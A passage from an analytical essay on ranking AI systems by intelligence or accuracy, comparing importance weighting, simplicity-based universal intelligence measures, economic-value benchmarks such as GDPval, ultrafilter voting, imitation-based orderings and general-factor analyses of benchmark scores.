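and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much of the solution the system could not get from its training and what its developers built in. If two systems reach the same skill at the same difficulty, and one of them needed half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that one scores twice as high.

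*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence by how faithfully a system's output matches a target concept, so a system that can never update itself may still be intelligent within its domain. The paper treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension. Much of the disagreement over whether intelligence has to involve learning is about what the word "intelligence" means. Someone who needs answers cares how accurate they are, but someone who wants to know how a system will cope with an unfamiliar job has reason to ask how it acquired its skill.

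An evaluator can answer most of the objection about practice by giving both programs the same training data and then testing them on new questions, ideally repeating this with different amounts of data. Suppose that after 100 practice questions, program F has an average loss of 0.20 and program G has 0.15. After 10,000, F has 0.10 and G has 0.12. G learns faster at first, but F ends up more accurate. If each amount of data counts as a separate question, F and G are incomparable under the accuracy ordering. Chen criticizes defining intelligence as learning efficiency partly because that definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Comparing the programs' losses at each amount of data doesn't require that assumption.

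Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison are similar. The systems must be able to learn the same tasks, they must have similar prior knowledge, and the evaluator must fix a level of skill that all of them can reach. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with the least experience on average. Comparing systems at a single level of skill can miss a crossing like the one between F and G. If the evaluator sets the level at a loss of 0.15, G reaches it first, but G may never reach 0.10.

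*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which counts the actions people and AI systems take to solve interactive environments they haven't seen before. An AI system beats the test if it needs no more actions than humans, averaged over a private set of environments. The benchmark's designers considered data, time, computation and risk, and chose the number of actions to represent all of them. A system's score therefore doesn't fall if it calculates for an hour before each move. The test prevents participants from practising on these environments, but it doesn't equalise what else they learned beforehand.

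Prior knowledge is the hardest part to equalise. Two programs can receive the same data and still differ in what their designers built into the code. Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose knowledge is similar enough. The choice and order of training examples also matter, because under his formula a better curriculum makes the same system more intelligent. Chen adds that "learning" means different things for humans and AI systems, and finds Chollet's emphasis on human-like intelligence somewhat anthropocentric.

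The choice of tasks is also unsettled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet's formula also needs a value for each task, and he describes these values as subjective. Retraining two programs on equal data creates two new systems. Comparing them may show which program learns better, but a customer choosing between C and D as sold still needs to know how accurately those versions predict.

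## Weighting questions by importance

A customer who has to choose between C and D can use the total-score definition, which ranks every pair. Let w_q be the importance weight of question q, and L_q(X) the loss of system X on that question. The total for X is

T(X) = w₁·L₁(X) + w₂·L₂(X) + …,

where no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and a lower total is better.

The total never reverses the accuracy ordering. If X dominates Y, no term in X's sum is larger than the matching term in Y's, so X's total cannot be higher. The two tie only if every question on which X did better has a weight of zero. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two systems only if they are incomparable on accuracy. For example, C's losses are lower than A's by 0.12, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 on the four questions. C's total is lower by a weighted average of these numbers, which lies between 0.05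 and 0.12 whatever the weights are.

### When the order changes

The table gives the total squared loss of the four example systems under four sets of weights. In the row 7:1:1:1, question 1 counts seven times as much as each of the others, so its weight is 0.7 and theirs are 0.1 each.

| Weights | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1:1 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.0775 |
| 4:1:1:1 | 0.140 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
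| 7:1:1:1 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 1:1:7:1 | 0.146 | 0.072 | 0.181 |

C leads with equal weights, D leads when question 1 counts seven times as much, and D comes last when question 3 does. C and D have the same losses on questions 2 and 4, so their order depends only on questions 1 and 3. D's loss is 0.03 lower on question 1 and 0.16 higher on question 3. D is ahead of C when 0.03·w₁ is greater than 0.16·w₃, or when question 1 weighs more than 16/3 (about 5.3) times as much as question 3.

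Question 2 could carry 90 percent of the weight without affecting this comparison. A question can therefore matter less than its weight suggests. If half the weight of a test is on sums that every system gets right, the ranking depends only on the other half.

The scoring rule can also change which system scores better. At 4:1:1:1, C has the lower squared loss, but D has the lower total log loss, 0.206 against C's 0.225. D wins under log loss once question 1 weighs about 2.9 times as much as question 3, but under squared loss the ratio has to reach about 5.3. The thresholds differ because squared loss flattens out near certainty, so raising the probability of the true answer from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.03. Log loss flattens less, so D gains more from the improvement. The two rules disagree for any ratio between 2.9 and 5.3, so an evaluator has to announce the rule along with the weights.

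### Infinitely many questions

A general ranking of systems may include every question that anyone could ask. There are infinitely many such questions, so their weights cannot all be equal. If every question had the same positive weight, a system that lost 0.1 on each question and one that lost 0.2 on each would both have an infinite total loss, so the totals would not show that the first was better. If every question had a weight of zero, all systems would tie at zero.

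The weights therefore need a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero. For example, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. With these weights, the total squared loss on yes-or-no questions is at most 1, but the total log loss is still infinite if a system's log loss doubles from each question to the next. An evaluator could instead average the losses over the first n questions and take the limit as n grows, but the limit can depend on the order of the questions, and the losses on any finite number of questions would not affect it.

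If the weights have a finite sum, a finite set of questions carries nearly all of the weight, though some series need many more questions than others. In the series above, the first ten questions carry 99.9 percent, and the first twenty carry all but a millionth. Suppose that one system leads another by 0.002 on the questions that carry 99.9 percent. The remaining questions can change the difference by at most 0.001 under squared loss, so the leader stays ahead even if it does as badly as possible on all of them.

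### Equal weight on every possible world

An evaluator who doesn't want to favour any kind of world might give all possible worlds the same weight. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and each combination is one world. Suppose first that the evaluator only marks guesses as right or wrong. The answer to question 1 is yes in eight worlds and no in the other eight, so either guess is right in half of them. Seeing earlier answers doesn't help. For example, two worlds begin with three yeses, and the fourth answer is yes in one and no in the other. All systems therefore tie, with an average of two right answers out of four.

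Scoring probabilities by squared loss breaks some of these ties, but it favours less confident systems. A system that gives one answer a probability of p has an average loss of ¼ + (p − ½)², which is lowest when p is 0.5. A and B now average 0.275 per question, C averages 0.345 and D averages 0.353, but a system that always answers 0.5 beats them all with 0.25. Two equally confident systems still tie, even if one is always right in the actual world and the other is always wrong.

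These are small cases of the "no free lunch" theorems, of which David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997, for optimisation algorithms. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves one for agents that act. His environments are machines with a finite number of states. Each action moves the machine to another state and produces an observation and a reward, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. The proof pairs up machines:

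1. Take any machine and change only the reward that it pays for one action in one state. The changed machine is also on the list, with the same weight.
2. The agent cannot have been in that state before, so it behaves identically in both machines until it gets there. If it then takes that action, it receives the old reward in one machine and the new reward in the other.
3. Over the whole list, each possible reward therefore comes up equally often at every step. Every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

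If a machine could return to a state, an agent could remember which action had worked there, and the second step would fail. Hibbard defends the condition that states never repeat by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from repeating a state exactly. People can still predict what happens next because new situations resemble old ones. On Hibbard's list, such resemblance doesn't help, because past behaviour gives no information about the future. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can learn from the past.

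People often use the theorems to argue that a successful algorithm needs knowledge specific to its field. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one general bias towards simplicity is enough for all interesting problems, by which they mean problems with some structure. Such problems are rare among all possible ones. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Relying on a bias towards simplicity therefore means assuming that the problems people face come from this small minority. The success of science is good evidence for that assumption, but it does not show how much weight each simple problem should get.

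### Weighting by simplicity

Tests of human intelligence already involve weights. One test may contain many logical puzzles and another more language, and cultures differ in which abilities they value. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, and try to solve it for machines without relying on any culture's preferences. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

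Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, represented by its policy.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a program can run and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program.
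- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

A higher score is better here because the formula adds up rewards instead of losses. The formula can still include tests of prediction. For example, an environment could consist of the four example questions, with a reward of a quarter of (1 − squared loss) for each. V would then be 0.955 for C and 0.9225 for D.

The weights have a finite sum because no valid program is the beginning of another. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). The tosses can produce at most one valid program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

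Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it continues with 58. Weighting by simplicity makes the environment that continues with 10 count for more, so an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

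"On average" matters because a good guess can turn out badly. In another of their examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For the first twelve rounds, answering yes wins the note, so an intelligent player answers yes again in the thirteenth. This time, the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might answer no and survive by luck. This environment contributes little to the score because describing the exception takes extra bits.

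*Universal Intelligence* gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe. A simple program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher, because it learns simple patterns in many environments. A version that remembers the last two rounds scores higher still, since it can also handle an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did before.

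The weights fall so steeply that simple environments dominate the score. A lead of 0.01 in one environment with a 10-bit program outweighs the largest possible lead, 1, in any single environment whose program has at least 17 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters (2019)* criticises the measure for this bias. Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but performance in the rest determines almost the whole score. Up to about 10^30 programs have 100 bits or fewer, which is far too many to test.

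Hibbard questions whether Occam's razor applies here. The principle favours short programs as answers, but this measure uses programs as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. He accepts that the weights must eventually shrink because there are infinitely many environments, and that short programs may deserve more weight if they are more likely to occur. Legg and Hutter's argument needs only the second reason, since they want to reward agents for expecting simple patterns. They deliberately weight by complexity rather than difficulty, because a very complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

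V also depends on how rewards from different rounds are weighted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 in each of the first 80 rounds as it explores and 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the first leads 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards count. Legg and Hutter avoid a separate setting for this by requiring the total reward in every environment to be at most 1, so each environment's rewards determine how much its early rounds matter.

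### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, describing chess takes only a few bits. Switching reference machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But a ten-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and a factor of 16/3 is enough to reverse the order of C and D.

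Hibbard shows that a machine can be chosen to give nearly all the weight to any one environment. For example, the environment could give a reward of 1 for beating a strong chess player and 0 otherwise. On the chosen machine, the one-bit program "1" runs this environment, and every other working program is an ordinary program with ten zeros in front of it. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue's score is about half its success rate at chess, and the simple program that learned elementary patterns scores close to zero.

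Leike and Hutter extend the problem to AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Whatever AIXI's first action is, they can choose a machine for the measure that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where this action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also show that for every policy a program can follow, even never doing anything, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any policy can. This machine puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives no more reward once the agent departs from it.

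Prediction is safer in one respect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* explains that a predictor that weights possible patterns by simplicity makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate without randomness, and that changing the machine changes this limit by a constant. The predictor can recover from a wrong prediction because it still sees the next symbol, while an agent may never find out what a different action would have brought. But this result concerns how well one predictor learns, and a ranking of C and D still depends on how much weight each question gets.

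In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, and they suggest allowing only simple machines. They expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and report that it hardly affected the order of their simple agents. Their expectation is plausible for agents that do well almost everywhere, because an agent that outscores another almost everywhere wins under most weights. But nobody has proved it in general, and close rivals such as C and D are the most likely to change places.

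A better reply would single out one machine as the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the weights he needed turned out not to exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines for which short programs translate to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule may also fail to exclude the rigged machines. If a rigged machine leaves about a thousandth of the weight for ordinary environments, it can run the standard machine's programs with ten extra bits. The length of the program that translates in the other direction depends on how long it takes to describe the favoured policy, and "do nothing" takes very few bits.

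Hibbard would give up some abstraction by writing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating, and the arithmetic makes the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar results. This is the most practical of the replies, but it replaces an arbitrary machine with a language chosen to suit the world people live in. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* predicts that any theoretical result that holds for every choice of machine will be weak.

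In 2007, Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among their measure's advantages. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". Once the reference machine is fixed, the score is as definite as a total weighted 7:1:1:1, although no program can compute it exactly. But the measure provides no reason for someone who prefers another machine to accept the score.

### Weighting by economic value

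Importance can also be measured in money rather than program length. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from economically valuable work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

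The researchers also put a dollar value on each task by multiplying the time it takes a professional by the median hourly wage in the occupation. In the subset, the values run from $12.59 to $4,114.20. But the headline result, the share of a model's deliverables that graders judged to be as good as the human's or better, counts every task equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in the 2025 test, at 47.6 percent. The researchers used economic value to choose the tasks, but if they had also weighted the tasks by it, the most valuable task would have counted about 327 times as much as the least valuable.

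Weighting tasks by dollar value would probably have lowered the models' scores, because they did worse on tasks longer than two hours, which tend to be worth more. Weights could also have changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led, so a firm that needs formatted slides could sensibly choose a different model from one that needs only text.

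Wages measure what it costs to have a task done, which can be very different from the harm done by getting it wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out catastrophic mistakes. Experts they asked to grade the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human rated about 3 percent of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. A short medical question that takes $20 of a nurse's time may therefore deserve more weight than a week of market research.

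People who agree to use money as the standard can still disagree about which money to count. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable systems pay off most. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. GDPval includes the first two of these. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the eleven fields have the same weight, so a field counts either equally or not at all. Today's wages are a reasonable guide to the work people already do, while expected revenue suits an investor but depends on a forecast.

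Neither standard gives any weight to unpaid work. OpenAI's *LifeVal* tests how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. Someone who spends an evening on a benefits form may care a great deal about the AI's answer, but that work adds nothing to GDP.

### Weighting by what is at stake

A user with a particular decision to make can weight each kind of question in proportion to how often it comes up multiplied by the cost of each unit of loss on it. Suppose a firm meets questions like 1 and 3 equally often, and each unit of squared loss costs it $600 on questions like 1 and $100 on questions like 3. Questions like 1 then get 6 times the weight of questions like 3, so the firm should choose D. If the cost on questions like 3 rises to $120, the ratio falls to 5 and C becomes the better choice.

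A user's stakes may determine the scoring rule as well as the weights, because the harm from an inaccurate prediction doesn't always follow squared loss. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the system gives it a probability above some threshold, and earns $1 for each correct action. With a threshold of 0.85, the user takes two correct actions with D and one with C. With a threshold of 0.65, the user takes three with D and four with C. With a threshold of 0.75, the user takes three with either system and has no reason to prefer one over the other.

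An evaluator who cares about flexibility can also consider how much help a system needs. For each goal, the evaluator records the system's best performance with no changes, with a page of instructions, with a large set of training examples and so on. One function gives less weight to performance that required larger changes, and a second, the *goal-importance function*, sets how much each goal counts. A system that does one job perfectly but needs rebuilding for any other gets a low score.

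Choosing either function also means choosing weights. Suppose one system scores 0.2 at drafting contracts without instructions and 0.8 with a page of them, while another scores 0.6 either way. If the two conditions count equally, the second system leads 0.6 to 0.5. If performance with instructions gets 80 percent of the weight, the first leads 0.68 to 0.6. A lawyer who drafts the same contract every day can write the instructions once and so has reason to prefer the first system, while someone with a new kind of request every hour may be better off with the second.

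Weights based on stakes are clearly justified, but only for the person whose stakes they are. They are also easy to abuse. D's supplier could find from the results that, under squared loss, D wins only if question 1 counts more than 16/3 times as much as question 3, and then announce that customers care most about question 1. Buyers can guard against this by writing down their weights before they see any scores. They seldom know their stakes exactly, but a rough estimate may be enough, since C wins at every ratio below 16/3.

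## Ranking systems without choosing weights

Someone who distrusts every set of weights can compare two systems by majority vote, counting each question as one vote for the system that did better on it, however small the lead. In the example, D beats A by three votes to one, so voting ranks a pair that the accuracy definition leaves unranked. C and D tie with one vote each because they did equally well on the other two questions.

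Giving each question one vote still weights the questions equally, and the result may not be a ranking. The table shows the probabilities that three more systems assign to the true answer.

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

X beats Y on questions 1 and 3, Y beats Z on questions 1 and 2, and Z beats X on questions 2 and 3. Each system loses to another on two of the three questions, so none comes first by majority vote.

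### An election among environments

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander looks for a voting rule that never ranks agents in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns the higher total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what such a rule can do. Arrow required that the group prefer one candidate to another whenever every voter does, and that the group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how the voters rank those two. With at least three candidates and finitely many voters, the only rules that meet both conditions and always produce a consistent ranking are dictatorships, in which the group copies one particular voter. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted total because a weighted total uses the size of each lead as well as its direction.

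A dictatorship of environments would judge every agent by its reward in a single environment. Alexander shows that this is a poor test because, for any agent, another can earn the same reward there by repeating the first agent's actions from memory and ignoring everything it observes.

Arrow's theorem no longer forces a dictatorship when there are infinitely many voters. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that each rule meeting Arrow's conditions then corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, which one can think of as a list of winning blocs. A collection of sets of environments is an ultrafilter if it meets four conditions:

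1. The empty set is not a winning bloc.
2. A winning bloc still wins if more environments join it.
3. The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
4. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more form a winning bloc. Condition 3 prevents circular rankings by requiring the overlap of any two winning blocs to be a winning bloc too. If X beats Y in one winning bloc and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z wherever the two blocs overlap, so X ranks above Z. Majority voting violates this condition because two majorities can overlap in less than a majority. In the table above, questions 1 and 3 form a majority, as do questions 1 and 2, but the two pairs share only question 1, which is not a majority.

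The same conditions explain why finitely many voters produce a dictator. Suppose the four example questions are the voters, and take a smallest winning bloc. If it contained two or more questions, pick one of them. By condition 4, either that question wins alone or the other three win together. If the three win, then by condition 3 the original bloc still wins without the chosen question. Either way there is a smaller winning bloc, which is a contradiction. So the smallest winning bloc is a single question, and that question determines the whole ranking. If it is question 1, the order is D, C, then A and B tied. If it is question 3, D comes last.

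With infinitely many environments, an ultrafilter can avoid this by containing no bloc of just one environment. Mathematicians call such an ultrafilter *free*. They can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. Suppose one agent does better in all the even-numbered environments and another in all the odd-numbered ones. The ultrafilter must contain one of these two sets, but the four conditions don't determine which. If it contains the even numbers, the same question arises for the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers, and so on without end. The usual proof relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption that infinitely many choices can be made together even if no rule describes them.

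A free ultrafilter also makes testing useless. The election compares every pair of agents, but by the argument about smallest blocs, no finite set of environments can win it, so the results from even a million environments don't settle which agent is more intelligent.

In return, the definition is simple enough to prove theorems about. For example, suppose a team acts as its first member if the first observation is an even number and as its second member if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail when intelligence is measured by a total score, because a member's high total may come from environments in which the team never uses it.

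Another theorem is harder to accept because it implies that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members. Suppose a program uses its first observation to tell whether a problem is chess or Go, then passes it to a chess expert or a Go expert accordingly. The program could dominate both experts under the accuracy definition, but in the election it ties with one of them, since either the environments where it plays as the chess expert form a winning bloc or the remaining environments do.

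Ignoring the size of a lead also has a drawback: an agent gains as much from winning by 0.00001 as from winning by 10,000. Alexander replies that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 produces an equally good environment, so the size of a reward means little. This is a fair point about abstract rewards, but it is weaker where the units mean something, such as when a firm knows what each error costs.

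The election also depends on judgements of importance. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* describes the ultrafilter as a master parameter that includes choices such as how much to value early rewards and how much risk to accept. These judgements are harder for a critic to examine than weights of 7:1:1:1, which can be stated outright.

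### Passing for another system

In the Turing test, a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaces the human with a second AI system. The test of X against Y has three steps:

1. A copy of Y acts as the judge. The tester tells it that it will talk either to another copy of Y or to X, with equal odds.
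2. If the partner is X, the tester instructs it to pretend to be Y. If the partner is a copy of Y, it simply replies to the judge's messages.
3. At the end of the conversation, the judge guesses which of the two it was talking to.

X is at least as intelligent as Y if the judge is right with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. X is strictly more intelligent if it meets this condition and Y fails the reverse test. Mitropolsky calls this relation a "Turing ordering".

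Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the real copies and a share f of the imitations. It is then right with probability

½s + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(s − f).

If it accepts 90 percent of the copies and 80 percent of the imitations, it is right 55 percent of the time, and X just passes with ε = 0.05. Measuring this takes many conversations, because even with 400 the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 55 percent is only two standard errors from guessing.

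The method is appealing because nobody has to choose questions or weights. If X can pass for Y, then X can do whatever Y does, as far as Y can tell. Mitropolsky adds that the test should still work after it becomes well known. Ordinary test questions lose their value when they leak into training data, whereas exposure to descriptions of this test may make systems better judges and imitators. The post announces experiments on leading AI systems but reports no results.

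The relation is not transitive in general. Suppose Y imitates Z perfectly but judges by tossing a coin. A program that prints nothing then passes for Y, because Y is right only half the time. Y also passes for Z, but if Z is a competent judge, it can tell the silent program from a copy of itself. So the silent program ranks at least as high as Y, and Y ranks at least as high as Z, but the silent program does not rank at least as high as Z.

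Mitropolsky acknowledges that transitivity is hard to prove and establishes it only for a restricted class of agents in a modified test. As judges, these agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate any other agent in the class. Their imitation of an agent must not depend on what came earlier in the conversation, and a judge may consult a fresh copy of itself. The proof then takes three steps:

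1. Suppose X passes for Y and Y passes for Z. When Y is the judge, it sometimes asks its partner to imitate Z. X's imitation of Z must look the same to Y as Y's own, or Y would catch X.
2. The two imitations must look the same to Z as well. Otherwise Y could show them to a copy of itself that is imitating Z, and use the copy's reaction to catch X.
3. Z cannot tell Y's imitation from the real thing, so it cannot tell X's from the real thing either.

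The second step assumes that Y actually uses this trick, and the post concedes that being able to use it is not enough. The allowance ε causes a further problem, because X's imitation can differ from Y's, and Y's from the real Z, by amounts that are each within the allowance but together exceed it.

A program that can write only French and one that can write only Welsh are incomparable, because each recognises the other immediately and so neither passes for the other. This contradicts Mitropolsky's further claim that any two agents are comparable, which would make the ordering total wherever it is transitive.

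It is even more doubtful that mimicry amounts to intelligence. The post compares the test to pseudorandom numbers, which can replace truly random ones because no efficient program can tell them apart. That guarantee covers every efficient judge, but the Turing ordering relies on a single judge, which may be a bad one. A system can also be impossible to imitate without being intelligent. Suppose all copies of a very simple program store the same secret key and use it to answer one another's challenges. No system without the key can give the right replies, so none can rank at or above the program, even if the program can do little else.

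The test can also fail to detect real ability. C is more accurate than A on all four questions, but if it always reports its best estimate, it answers 0.8 where a copy of A would answer 0.6, and A can detect the difference. To rank above A, C would have to be able to give worse answers on request. The Turing ordering therefore measures the range of behaviour a system can produce, which matters much more for a system that has to play many roles than for one that has to predict the weather.

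### A scale of infinite numbers

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, scores idealised agents without any test questions. These agents spend eternity listing statements that they know, all of which are true, and they neither act nor observe.

The scores are *ordinals*, numbers that continue the count past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω·3 and ω². Some programs represent ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0, and a program that prints other such programs represents the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. A program that prints a program for every whole number therefore represents ω. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal it can recognise from such programs.

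These scores rank every pair of idealised agents. They also allow for a designer who builds better and better agents forever but stays ahead of them all, for example with a score of ω² against ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. With ordinary numbers, agents whose scores rose by at least 1 each time would eventually pass the designer. But the measure in effect puts all the weight on one mathematical skill, and it gives no score to A, B, C or D, which report probabilities rather than lists of certain truths. Alexander grants that true intelligence is probably not a total ordering, and defends the measure as a simplification comparable to IQ.

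### Weights taken from the data

IQ research offers a more practical way to avoid choosing weights. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general ability, g, to explain this. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in the benchmark scores of language models.

One common method is principal component analysis. The researcher first puts all the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. The method then finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, the differences among the systems tested. If each pair of K tests has the same correlation r, where r is not negative, all the weights are equal and the sum accounts for a share of

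(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K.

For five tests, this is 20 percent if the scores are unrelated, 60 percent if r is 0.5, and 100 percent if r is 1.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, after starting with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face and removing near-duplicates. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. In a factor analysis, a general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in humans. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but a statistical model with all four failed. One with a single additional factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably.

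Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests cover a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability, and that this may inflate the general factor. They also dropped some questions on which scores did not rise with scores on the rest of the test. Test designers often do this to remove faulty questions, but it also removes questions on which generally strong models do no better than weak ones.

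Smaller and later studies have found more mixed results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found several abilities among 29 models tested on HELM, a collection of language benchmarks. Comprehension, the largest, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Abilities that correlate this strongly could still share a general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one general ability explained nearly all the differences between models on BBH and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks that each cover many kinds of task. That ability explained the least on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

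Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the factor changes over time. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. Part of this reflects progress, since older models score lower across the benchmarks, and removing the trend over time reduced the share to 77 percent. The share was 92 percent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall between the two periods to developers' growing specialisation. That is plausible, but with only seven models in each group, a few unusual ones could account for much of the fall.

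Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that 7 of the 10 pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this apparent trade-off between skills. The factor weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remaining scores therefore add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and advanced science correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, while school arithmetic and advanced science correlate at −0.80.

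Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.631 in one comparison when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.989 when it also received a description in words. On a pattern-completion test, people did much better with pictures than with text. Results on the new tests correlated positively with the standard benchmarks, but one could not tell from a high general score how much a model's performance depended on the form of the question.

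### What the data cannot choose

Whoever decides how many tests of each kind to include indirectly chooses the weights, even when the weights are calculated from the data. Suppose a set contains two language tests with identical results and one mathematics test whose results are unrelated to them. The first component gives the language tests equal weight and the mathematics test none. If the set instead contains one language test and two mathematics tests with identical results, the mathematics tests get all the weight.

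The method gives a worse result for the four example systems, because it puts a negative weight on question 3. If the score on each question is the probability a system gave to the true answer, the first component explains 74 percent of the variance, and its weights on the four questions are 0.58, 0.58, −0.08 and 0.58. The third weight is negative because D, which does best overall on the other three questions, does badly on question 3. D now ranks above C, and with these weights C would raise its overall score by answering question 3 less accurately.

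In practice, nobody would run this analysis on only four systems. Krakauer's five weights all lie between 0.44 and 0.46, so the score is close to a plain average of the standardised results. But it still depends on which systems are in the sample, since each new one changes the averages, spreads and correlations. Adding a fifth system can therefore change the order of C and D. The ultrafilter election avoids this because its ranking of two agents depends only on those two.

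### Whether all systems fit on one scale

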